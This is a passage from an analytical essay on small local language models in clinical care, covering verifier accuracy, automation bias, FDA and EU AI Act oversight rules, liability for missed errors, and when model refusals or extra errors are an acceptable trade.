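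If 15 of every 100 notes had an omission, about the share that Fox and colleagues confirmed in scribes' notes, the single prompt would correctly flag 13 notes and wrongly flag 38. A clinician who finds nothing wrong in three out of four flagged notes may soon stop checking them. The true number of false flags may be lower because some notes without a confirmed error probably had an omission that the researchers' strict review rejected. After the researchers set a new threshold using these notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of notes with an omission and 5.2% of the others. A clinic would have to reset the threshold using its own notes.

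A false flag wastes less time when it is specific. The single prompt gives only a score, so the clinician has to reread the note against the transcript. The separate steps identify the missing fact, which she can look for in seconds, but they cost 45 cents per note, ten times as much as the single prompt.

False flags do more damage when a system corrects its output automatically. Masimov and colleagues' checker raised 606 flags, of which 235 were wrong, and some of these led the system to replace a correct claim with a false one. The correction step introduced 17 of the 49 real errors still flagged in the final answers. The Optum system could also introduce errors this way, although its program protects sections without objections from changes.

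It may be safer to show doubtful claims to the clinician than to rewrite them. Masimov and colleagues had another model recheck 300 claims that their checker had accepted, and the second model disputed 11. An internist judged three of those 11 to be wrong, compared with two of 89 claims on which the models agreed. These numbers are small, but they suggest that clinicians could use disagreement between models to decide which claims to check first.

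### Verifiers that run on local hardware

A clinic that wants to keep its data on site needs a verifier that runs on site too. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) built one with 4 billion parameters in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*. They used GPT-4o, a cloud model, to create training examples with deliberate errors of different severity, and trained the small model to grade them. The trained model can run on an ordinary graphics card.

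Twelve physicians graded 840 outputs from six tasks, such as summarising radiology reports and answering questions about medicines. The researchers then compared the models' verdicts with the physicians':

| Verifier | Unsafe outputs flagged | Safe outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 4B model, before fine-tuning | 85.8% | 35.7% |
| 4B model, after fine-tuning | 83.9% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o, before fine-tuning | 83.5% | 13.9% |

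The local verifier caught about as many unsafe outputs as GPT-4o but flagged nearly twice as many safe ones. Fine-tuning mainly reduced its false flags, but it didn't help with every task. On consultation notes, the small model's score for assigning one of four risk grades fell from 0.552 to 0.490 after fine-tuning.

If these rates applied to Ren's assistant in Zanzibar, the local verifier would be useful. Of 100 answers, 16 would be harmful, and the verifier would stop about 13 of those along with 21 of the 84 acceptable ones. The nurse would receive 66 answers, three of them harmful. She would lose about 1.6 acceptable answers for each harmful one stopped, compared with five if the system withheld answers at random.

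The real result would probably be worse. Most of Aali and colleagues' tasks gave the verifier a source to compare with the output, and many of the errors were deliberate. Ren's assistant gives medical advice, where a small verifier may have the same gaps in knowledge as the small model that wrote the answer. The two could then share errors, as a clinician and a model can.

Other local verifiers perform narrower checks. *EviGen* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts a patient's risk of a condition from years of records and explains its prediction with quotations. An ordinary program checks that each quotation appears in the record it cites, and an 8-billion-parameter model then flags doubtful steps in the reasoning for the clinician. The quotation check could run on almost any device and can reliably catch an invented quotation, but it doesn't show whether a real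 quotation supports the conclusion. Outside medicine, *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models* (Cheung, 2025) uses several small models to check each sentence of an answer against a source and reports a 10% improvement in detection scores.

Methods for detecting omissions locally are less advanced. Fox and colleagues used large cloud models, and their more successful method needed extensive reasoning, which would be slow on a phone.

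### Whether clinicians check less after a verifier

A doctor who catches a third of omissions and a verifier that catches 37% would together catch 58% if their misses were independent. But the doctor may check less carefully when she knows the output has passed a verifier, just as readers may relax with a more accurate model. The errors the verifier misses may also be harder for her to see.

The closest clinical evidence comes from prescribing software. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each case contained one dangerous prescribing error. The software had no checker in some cases, correctly warned of the error in others, and in the rest missed the error and gave a false warning about a safe medicine.

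| Software | Cases in which students missed the error |
|---|---|
| No checker | 49.1% |
| Correct warning | 8.3% |
| No warning of the error, false warning elsewhere | 77.8% |

The students had a drug reference on the screen and were told to always check the warnings against it. They still missed far more errors when the checker failed to flag them than when there was no checker. The software showed no "verified" label, so the absence of a warning may have been enough to reassure them. The false warning may also have distracted them. Experienced clinicians might do better.

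These results give a rough idea of how good a verifier has to be. If it flags a share *s* of errors, and users behave like these students, the share they catch is

s × 91.7% + (1 − s) × 22.2%

This is higher than the 50.9% they caught without a checker only if *s* is above about 41%. Fox and colleagues' methods, which flagged 25% to 37% of omissions in the experiment, would then leave more omissions uncorrected than using no checker. The single prompt would still help with critical omissions, and a checker that flagged 84% of errors would help a great deal. The threshold would be lower if the false warnings caused some of the students' misses. For example, it would be 28% if students caught 35% of unflagged errors instead of 22%.

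A direct test of a "verified" label would be better evidence. A clinic could test its own staff by planting errors that the verifier is known to miss and showing half of them with the label. About 60 errors in each group would usually be enough to detect a drop from 50% to 25% in the share of errors that staff catch.

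## What the law expects of the reviewer, and who answers for a missed error

If a verifier and then the doctor miss an error, it ends up in a document she has signed. American and European law both give her review an important role, but neither requires evidence that reviewers catch any particular share of errors. The rules mostly concern what the software must allow her to do. Whether she must pay for a missed error depends largely on negligence law, which judges developed long before language models existed.

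### When American law exempts the software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software can count as a device. In 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the definition. To qualify, the developer must intend the software to meet four conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or monitoring equipment.
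- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's history or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that, unlike the statute, is not binding. The current edition, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January, which had replaced a 2022 version.

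Software that meets all four conditions needs no FDA clearance, so the agency does not check how often the software is wrong. The exemption relies on clinicians to judge each recommendation, but developers don't have to measure how well clinicians do this. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests to check whether their design allows independent review.

Several systems described earlier would fail at least one condition. LENOHA would fail because it advises patients, and the exemption covers only software for professionals. Nurses count as professionals if they hold a licence or registration. A model can qualify if it works from a radiologist's written report, but not if it analyses the image itself.

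Urgent decisions also fall outside the exemption. The FDA reasons that clinicians making critical, time-sensitive decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, and that automation bias increases under such pressure. Software that estimates a patient's general risk of a heart attack or stroke can be exempt, but software that predicts one in the next 24 hours cannot. An American version of EaseHealth that warned of eclampsia during a delivery would very probably count as a device.

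The FDA sets no minimum review time. In its examples of exempt software, the decision isn't urgent and the developer expects the clinician to have enough time and training. But a clinic could use such a product for routine decisions in five-minute appointments, which would not give the clinician enough time.

The 2026 guidance relaxed the FDA's position on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency still considers such software a device, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". The missing definition is a problem when the model is error-prone, because a single diagnosis is acceptable if the alternatives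 are highly improbable, but a model will also present only one if it has overlooked the right diagnosis.

The guidance doesn't mention generative models. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains that the FDA looks at what a tool is for, not how it works. A language model that summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis based on guidelines can therefore benefit from the relaxed policy. A chatbot that answers any medical question is harder to classify, because some users will ask it about emergencies whatever its developer intended.

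### Whether a small model can show the basis of its advice

The independent-review condition requires more than showing the clinician a paragraph of reasons. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the method, the data behind it and the clinical validation results. The software should also show which patient facts it used and which were missing.

The FDA gives two examples of software it would regulate as a device because the reviewer gets too little information, even though neither is for urgent decisions and a professional reads every recommendation. One suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. Its developer does not adequately disclose which parts of the record the algorithm uses, how the training and validation cases differed, or which factors drove a recommendation. The other ranks treatments for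 depression using a database of clinical studies, but doesn't provide the full studies or identify the ones that best match the patient.

A small model that answers from memory has much the same faults. It cannot reliably identify the source of a claim, and a clinic that downloaded it may know little about its training data. If a clinician asks for its reasons, the explanation it generates may not describe how it reached the answer. A confidence score, such as the one HARISSA attaches, can help her judge how far to trust the answer, but does not show her the basis for it. A model used this way, whether small or large, would probably fail the independent-review condition.

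A model that retrieves guideline passages, as Ren's does, has a better chance. The FDA accepts a system that lists treatments for kidney failure if it identifies the guidelines, shows how the patient matches their criteria and flags missing information. A small local model could do this for a narrow task, though its developer would still need to describe its validation, and the passage it retrieves would have to support the advice.

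### Human oversight in the European AI Act

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies or institutions responsible for developing a system, to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

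A hospital that uses a high-risk system is a deployer. Under *Article 26*, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

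These duties go further than the American conditions because they apply to the reviewer's circumstances as well as the software. A hospital that assigned the review to an untrained nurse with no power to reject the output would break the rules. It is less clear whether "necessary support" includes enough time to check the output, since the article doesn't mention time.

The AI Act's duty on automation bias is weaker than it first appears. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act puts too much of the burden on providers and neglects other causes of the bias, including the context in which people work. Being aware of the bias may also do little to prevent it. The doctors in the first Lahore trial had trained in judging AI answers critically, but wrong advice still appeared to mislead them.

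Much will depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the screen has an override button and a warning about automation bias, but finding out whether staff use the button when they should would take an experiment, such as planting errors.

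Hospitals don't yet have to meet these requirements. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules now apply in two stages:

- From 2 December 2027, they cover the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include triage of emergency patients.
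- From 2 August 2028, they cover AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices.

The Commission proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act. The Council and Parliament rejected the exemption in May 2026, according to the German law firm Gleiss Lutz.

Until those dates, the Medical Device Regulation contains the main EU safety rules for clinical software. It places almost all medical device software in class IIa or higher, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. An independent body must assess software in these classes, and this requirement also makes any AI in the software high-risk under the AI Act. In December 2025, the Commission proposed revising the device rules. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) predicts that the change would put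 some software in lower classes, while the Solicitors Journal article suggests it would largely confirm the present position. Legislators were still considering the proposal in March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

### Whether running a downloaded model makes a hospital its manufacturer

The developer of an open-weight model may never have intended it for patient care. In the EU, a hospital that sets up the model as a clinical tool probably becomes a manufacturer, though downloading the file alone doesn't make it one.

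The best available guide is the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023), from a body that represents the member states. It isn't binding and doesn't discuss language models, but it counts medical software that a hospital develops for its own staff as an in-house device. It also treats making a device out of another type of product as manufacture. In a closely parallel case, the rules for in-house devices apply when a hospital gives a medical purpose to a product sold only for research. The device rules generally don't govern how professionals use products, so an individual doctor who consults a general chatbot on her own initiative is in a different position.

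A hospital that makes an in-house device avoids most of the Medical Device Regulation, including the independent assessment. In return, it has to meet several conditions:

- The device must meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, which cover risks from mistakes by users.
- The hospital must run a quality management system, document the design and performance of the device, and publish a declaration about it.
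- It must review experience from clinical use and correct problems.
- It must justify why an equivalent certified product can't meet its patients' specific needs at the appropriate level of performance.
- It can't transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.

These conditions weaken some of the usual reasons for choosing a local model. The Coordination Group excludes devices that a hospital makes purely to save money, without a clinically relevant reason. It is unclear from the guidance whether keeping data on site would count as a clinical reason. A hospital that could buy an equivalent certified system would find it hard to justify making its own. A practice with three doctors and no IT staff would struggle to run a quality management system.

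The ban on transfers also makes it harder for clinics to use identical systems and pool their test results. A hospital can't give its system to an independent clinic, but it could share written instructions for building one, because the guidance doesn't count those as a device. The clinic could then build its own copy from the same public model and would be responsible for that copy. BioMed Alliance (2026) welcomes proposed changes that would let hospitals transfer in-house devices when patients would benefit.

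In-house status also affects oversight duties. A table from the Coordination Group's later guidance on AI, which Hogan Lovells reproduces, indicates that in-house devices do not qualify as high-risk as medical devices. Mondaq's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge for AI* gives the same interpretation. On that reading, the AI Act's human oversight requirements apply to a hospital that buys a certified diagnostic tool but not to one that builds its own. Emergency triage would be an exception because the Act lists it separately.

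| What the hospital does | Position under the device rules | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a certified system in class IIa or above | User | Deployer of a high-risk system, with duties from August 2028 |
| Sets up a downloaded model for its own staff to use in diagnosis | Manufacturer of an in-house device | Probably not high-risk |
| Sets up a downloaded model for emergency triage | Manufacturer of an in-house device | Provider of a high-risk system, with duties from December 2027 |
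| Gives its system to a separate legal entity | Manufacturer without the in-house exemption | Provider of a high-risk system if it is in class IIa or above |

The third row follows from *Article 25*, under which anyone who changes the purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must normally help by supplying technical documentation and explaining known faults. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

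Fine-tuning raises the separate question of whether the hospital has made a new general-purpose *model*. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a test based on whether the modification used a third of the original model's training computation. Fine-tuning on a thousand or so patient records would use far less.

### Advice from the World Health Organization

Neither American nor European law protects a patient in Luweero or Zanzibar. In January 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in more than one kind of data, such as text and images. The WHO warns that automation bias may lead health workers to overlook errors they would otherwise have noticed, or to leave difficult choices to the model. It recommends that governments assign a regulator to assess and approve models for health care, and that independent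 auditors examine widely used models after release.

These recommendations have no force until a government acts on them. They assign much of the work of finding errors to regulators and auditors, who can examine thousands of outputs rather than only the ones a single midwife sees.

### Whether the final say puts responsibility in the right place

Some people think responsibility belongs with whoever makes the final decision. The Federation of American Hospitals (2020) made a legal version of this argument against an earlier FDA draft. It objected to the agency regulating software that "drives" or "guides" clinical decisions when a human makes the decision.

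One moral argument for holding the clinician responsible is that she can examine the patient and reject the model's advice. She also already answers for how she uses laboratory results and a junior colleague's opinion. If she had no responsibility for the outcome, she would have less reason to check the advice, and an injured patient might face a software company and a hospital that each blamed the other.

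In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how this arrangement can go wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, although she had little control over it, and the system and its makers escape it. Elish drew on accidents in other industries, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447.

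The nurse with a phone and five minutes fits this description. She didn't choose the model or decide how many patients to see that morning. If the model omits a warning she has never learned, telling her she had the final say doesn't show what she could have done differently. The duty to review may then mainly benefit the people who installed the system, by giving them someone else to blame.

Defenders of the clinician's responsibility can reply that she is free to ignore the model. This reply is strong when she can see a reason to doubt its advice, but weak when an error looks like sound advice, since she could avoid such errors only by checking everything or never using the system. They can also argue that clinicians would become careless if others took the blame. The experiments with written cases can't test this, because no doctor in them risked a lawsuit.

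Reviewers do catch some errors, and in some experiments most of them, so *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes too far in claiming that there is no evidence that oversight works. A critic quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* makes the more defensible complaint that too many people see oversight "as a panacea".

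Clinicians can sometimes be to blame, even if Elish's argument is right. It makes sense to ask, for each error, who could realistically have prevented it. If a note records half the correct dose and the doctor has the transcript open beside it, she could have caught the error. If a model gives a slightly wrong heart-rate threshold to a nurse who can't look it up, the developer could have prevented the error by displaying the guideline, or the clinic could have by giving her a copy.

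Responsibility is harder to assign when most clinicians miss an error. Only five of the 20 doctors in Biro and colleagues' study corrected the reply about the child with ketoacidosis, although all of them had the signs in front of them. Each of the other 15 could have caught the error, and a patient would be right to expect them to. But a clinic that knew three in four of its doctors would miss such an error, and relied on their review anyway, would share the blame. Punishing one doctor would also do little to stop the next one from missing it.

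### Liability for following or overriding the advice

A clinician is generally liable in negligence if her care fell below the standard expected of a competent colleague and this harmed the patient. She has no defence merely because she followed a model's bad advice, nor is she automatically negligent if she overrode good advice. The FDA's classification of the software doesn't determine whether she is liable.

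Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this rule encourages doctors to use AI to confirm standard care. A doctor who departs from standard care on a model's advice takes a legal risk even if the model is right. This caution may protect patients from a small model that is often wrong, but it also limits what they could gain when the model detects something unusual.

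Two American experiments suggest how jurors might judge doctors who use AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had 2,000 adults each read one of four stories in which a doctor's decision harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice in favour of standard care gave the doctor no similar protection. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) found that participants were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI had flagged it.

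These were reactions to short stories, and a real jury would hear expert witnesses. But if clinicians expect more blame for overriding a model than for following it, they have a reason to defer to it, which undermines the purpose of review. A clinic's logs could strengthen that reason by preserving every warning a clinician dismissed. They might also help the clinician if they showed that she had 40 patients that day and that the model left out the crucial fact.

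The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products released from 9 December 2026, will give patients another route to compensation. It treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim for a defect without proving that anyone was careless. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a patient may have no claim against whoever released the model. But it also counts as manufacturers those who develop a product for their own use, so a hospital that turns a downloaded model into a clinical tool may be liable for its defects even if neither the hospital nor the clinician was negligent.

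## When the trade is acceptable

Premise 5 is that the errors left after refusals, automatic checks and review do less harm than the best alternative available to the clinic. Testing this has to start with evidence of benefit, because a count of the remaining errors leaves out the errors the model prevents. A model that leaves ten errors in a hundred consultations may still improve care if it prevents twenty that the clinicians would have made on their own.

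### Whether reviewed advice improves care

The largest body of evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, which uses the cloud model GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes as she completes each part of the record, but leaves every decision to her. A green mark means the model found no problem. Yellow offers advice she can open or ignore, and red opens a warning she must acknowledge before continuing.

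Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and the study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%. Treatment included patient education and follow-up as well as medicines. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error.

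The raters also saw only the notes. The tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

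*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later trial of patient outcomes, with different funding, involving 103 clinical officers and about 9,300 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment counted as a failure if, for example, a patient came back within 14 days with the same symptoms or needed emergency care. This happened to 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but it was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per thousand patients to one more. Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes as better.

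Reviewers linked none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths during the trial to the tool. That is weak evidence about rare harms, because detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

The benefit at Penda also depended on persuading clinicians to use the advice. In the first weeks of the earlier study, clinicians who could see the red warnings left about as many unresolved as those who could not. Penda then coached the clinicians who could see them and told each one how they ranked against their colleagues. Their share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group that could not see the warnings, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%. This pressure made sense because the model's warnings were usually sound. In the later trial, experts rated only 4.2% of 1,000 outputs behind red warnings as unsafe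 or inappropriate to any degree. If a model is often wrong, ranking clinicians by how seldom they leave a warning unresolved would reward automation bias.

The other strong result is from specialist care. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), nine general cardiologists reviewed the test results of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from AMIE, a system built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Heart specialists who did not know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones.

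In 6.5% of cases, the assisted cardiologists reported a hallucination that was probably clinically significant. The study cannot establish O'Sullivan and colleagues' conclusion that cardiologists identify most hallucinations, because only the cardiologists counted them and they may have missed some. The finding that their final assessments contained fewer errors is firmer, since it doesn't depend on knowing what share of the hallucinations they caught. The study used only past cases, nobody examined a patient, and the researchers do not consider such systems ready for live care.

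AI Consult and AMIE both used capable cloud models, not small local ones. Their results show that a clinician working with such a model can do better than the clinician alone, at least on paper. How much of that benefit remains with a weaker model depends on how many more errors it makes and how many of them the clinician catches.

### The catch rate a small model needs

Suppose the real alternative to a small model is a larger one, with the same clinician reviewing either. Write *e* for a model's error rate and *c* for the catch rate. The small model leaves no more errors than the large one if

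e(small) × (1 − c(small)) ≤ e(large) × (1 − c(large))

which rearranges to

c(small) ≥ 1 − [e(large) / e(small)] × (1 − c(large))

This is simple arithmetic, not a finding from any of the studies. It assumes that a caught error does no harm, that reviewers don't make correct answers worse, and that all errors matter equally.

Alkiek and colleagues' medical exam results provide error rates for this comparison. Their 27-billion-parameter model, which needs a server, got 11.6% of the MedQA questions wrong. The table shows what share of a smaller model's errors reviewers would have to catch to leave the same error rate.

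| Smaller model | Errors | If reviewers catch none of the larger model's errors | If they catch a third | If they catch half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, answering directly | 21.2% | 45% | 64% | 73% |
| 9B, answering directly | 16.7% | 31% | 54% | 65% |
| 4B, reasoning first | 13.8% | 16% | 44% | 58% |

Doctors checking patient messages caught a third of the faulty drafts. If reviewers catch the same share of the larger model's errors, they must catch about 64% of the 4-billion-parameter model's errors to let no more through when it answers directly. If the smaller model reasons first, they need to catch only 44%, but it is about eight times slower. This second comparison slightly favors the smaller model because the larger model answered without reasoning first.

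Nobody reviewed these answers, and exam errors only illustrate how much reviewers would have to catch. But the table shows that better review does not favour the small model. The more errors reviewers catch from the large model, the more they must catch from the small one to leave equally few. If they catch the same share from both, the 4-billion-parameter model always leaves 1.8 times as many errors, though the absolute gap shrinks as review improves. It falls from 9.6 errors per hundred questions with no review to 6.4 when reviewers catch a third of the errors and about one when they catch 90%.

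A small model could meet the requirement if its errors were much easier to see, which no study has shown. Otherwise, the clinic needs a benefit worth the extra errors. If *h* is the average harm of an uncaught error and *b* is the benefit per question that only the local model brings, the trade is acceptable when

b ≥ h(small) × e(small) × (1 − c(small)) − h(large) × e(large) × (1 − c(large))

If reviewers catch a third of errors and the errors are equally severe, the benefit of running the model locally has to outweigh 6.4 uncaught errors per hundred questions. Saving five cents per answer could hardly do that. Getting answers without a connection might, but a clinic with an unreliable connection can use a cloud model when it is connected and the small model when it is not.

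In some places the alternative is a clinician with no model. Her own error rate is then the obvious thing to compare, but a model can also lead her away from a right answer. In the hypothetical audit that Amoei and colleagues use, the model is right in 80 of 1,000 cases where the clinician is wrong, and wrong in 60 where she is right. If she accepts a share *x* of the helpful corrections and a share *y* of the misleading ones, the model reduces her errors when

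80x > 60y

Data from the Penda clinics give rough estimates of *x* and *y*. In the trial, clinicians at least partly followed the advice behind 77% of red warnings. In the Kenyan study of an earlier version of the tool, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), clinicians adopted 59% of the harmful advice. At those rates, a model would reduce errors as long as there were fewer than 1.3 cases where it could mislead the clinician for every case where it could correct her. A strong model working with clinical officers very probably meets that condition. A 4-billion-parameter model might or might not, and we can't tell from published error rates because they don't show which cases the clinician would have got right.

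*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau et al., 2026) compared five models, including MedGemma, with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases. Panels of physicians judged the answers without knowing who had written them. A clinic could use the same method on a smaller sample of its own cases to find out whether the trade is acceptable, provided it counted the results case by case, as in a paired-error audit.

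### The price at which refusal pays

The second trade exchanges useful answers for fewer errors. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is wrong, *c* the catch rate for such answers, *h* the harm of an uncaught error and *k* the cost of leaving the question to the clinician. The system should defer when

p × (1 − c) × h > k

Alkiek and colleagues also assign a penalty to deferral, but their formula applies the full penalty for every wrong answer the system delivers. The factor (1 − c) is an untested addition to their method that accounts for the errors a reviewer would catch. It assumes that a correct answer does no harm and that catching an error takes no time.

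HARISSA was wrong on 53% of the exam questions it deferred. The table gives the burden of deferral as a fraction of the harm from one uncaught error.

| Catch rate for the doubtful answers | Deferring them pays if each deferral costs less than |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.26 |
| 70% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.05 |

Refusal is therefore most useful where review is weakest. A clinic whose staff catch 30% of the model's errors should accept losing a fair number of correct answers to avoid those errors. If staff catch 90%, it should accept losing very few, because staff would catch most of the errors anyway and refusal would mainly remove correct answers. The catch rate should be measured on doubtful answers, since it may differ from the average.

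The rule is harder to apply than it looks in the table because *c* and *k* are connected. A nurse who misses most of the model's errors often does so because she does not know the answer, and then she will also do badly when the model refuses. Suppose she would be wrong on 40% of the deferred questions by herself, and would spot the model's error whenever she knew the right answer. If she saw the model's answers, 53% of which are wrong, she would be wrong on only 21% of the questions (0.53 × 0.40). Deferring to her would therefore nearly double her errors.

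Under these assumptions, returning a question to an unaided clinician helps only if she would otherwise miss more than 75% of the model's wrong answers. The Australian students who prescribed with faulty software exceeded that rate, missing 78% of the errors when the checker misled them, but they already missed 49% without a checker. If doubtful answers affected clinicians in the same way, and 53% of those answers were wrong, clinicians would make errors in 45% of cases with the answers and 49% without them. Those figures come from a different task and are too close to establish whether refusal helps, but they show that automation bias alone doesn't guarantee that it does.

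A model's refusal is clearly worthwhile when it leads the clinician to something better than her own memory, such as a dosing table, a colleague on the phone or a referral. The choice of fallback therefore matters as much as the method for deciding when the model should refuse.

### A discharge summary with the record open

A discharge summary is one of the easier cases because the reviewer has the patient's record and often knows the patient. She can find a wrong date or an invented test result by checking the draft against the record.

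The best alternative to a small model may be a larger model or a doctor writing without AI, and these set very different standards. In the company comparison of notes by Palm and colleagues, 31% of the AI's notes and 20% of the doctors' contained hallucinations. To match the doctors, reviewers would have had to correct about 35% of the faulty AI notes (1 − 20/31), which is close to what doctors achieved with patient messages. A small model would probably produce more faulty notes, so reviewers would need to correct a larger share of them.

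Reviewers can need to catch a much larger share of a small model's errors than of a larger model's, particularly when the errors are dangerous. In the Optum experiment with consultation notes, the small model's final drafts contained 13 critical hallucinations and GPT-4.1's contained one. If reviewers caught a third of GPT-4.1's critical errors, they would have to catch 95% of the small model's to leave as few. This ratio is very uncertain because GPT-4.1's drafts contained only one critical error, but it is a good reason to calculate the required catch rate separately for errors that could kill someone.

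A clinic can avoid much of this problem by using an ordinary program to copy the allergies, medicines and test results from the record into the summary. The small model then writes only the account of the hospital stay, where a mistake is usually less dangerous. Omissions remain a weakness, since clinicians with the source beside them caught only half of them. Before opening the draft, the doctor should list the few points that the next doctor must know, and then check that the draft includes them.

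If the model leaves a doubtful passage blank, the doctor only has to write it herself. Lijo's illustrative values are 10 minutes for a repair and 600 for an uncaught error. If writing the passage also takes 10 minutes, deferral is 0.017 times as burdensome as an uncaught error, well below the 0.05 that is worth accepting even when review catches 90% of errors. At that catch rate, the system should still leave out anything with more than about a 17% chance of being wrong.

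A practice that cannot run or buy a larger model can justify using a small one for this task if reviewing a summary takes less time than writing one. The choice is harder to justify at a hospital with a server, which could run a larger model.

### A newborn's drug dose in an offline clinic

Suppose a nurse working offline asks the model for a gentamicin dose for a 3 kg baby. She can't check the answer without a dosing table, and if she had one, she wouldn't need the model.

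Under the deferral rule, the severity of a wrong dose counts against both answering and refusing, because the nurse may also give a wrong dose if the model refuses. The possible harm to the baby therefore doesn't settle the matter on its own. If errors from both sources are equally harmful, severity cancels out and the choice depends on which error rate is lower. In the earlier invented example, refusing was better if the nurse had a table, and answering was better if she had only her memory.

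But a clinic that can run a language model doesn't have to rely on the nurse's memory for doses. A phone or laptop with several gigabytes of memory can also hold the national dosing tables, and a few lines of code can look up the dose per kilogram and multiply it by the baby's weight. The nurse can still enter the wrong weight, so the screen should show the table's entry and the calculation beside the result. Premise 5 fails for doses because the same device can always offer a better alternative to using the model.

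This does not rule out help with the rest of a newborn's care. Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) built a system around Kenya's national protocols and evaluated it in the routine work of two public health facilities, as they report in *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*. The evaluation was early-stage, and any clinic adopting such a system would still have to measure errors and catch rates on its own cases.

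A few drugs will be missing from any table. A nurse who needs one of them will have nothing to look up, but a small model is probably less reliable on drugs too rare for the national tables. The system should refuse to answer, and the clinic should decide in advance whom the nurse calls or where she sends the baby.

### A list of diagnoses in an emergency department

Reviewers have the least to check against in diagnosis. In the emergency department study, the best small model left the right diagnosis out of its three suggestions for 26% of patients, compared with 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If doctors supplied the missing diagnosis in a third of the larger model's failures, they would have to do so in 59% of the small model's failures for the two final miss rates to be equal. They might have only minutes to notice these omissions.

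Most emergency departments also have better alternatives, such as senior doctors, a cloud model under contract or a larger local model. For them, using the small model to produce the first list of diagnoses does not satisfy premise 5.

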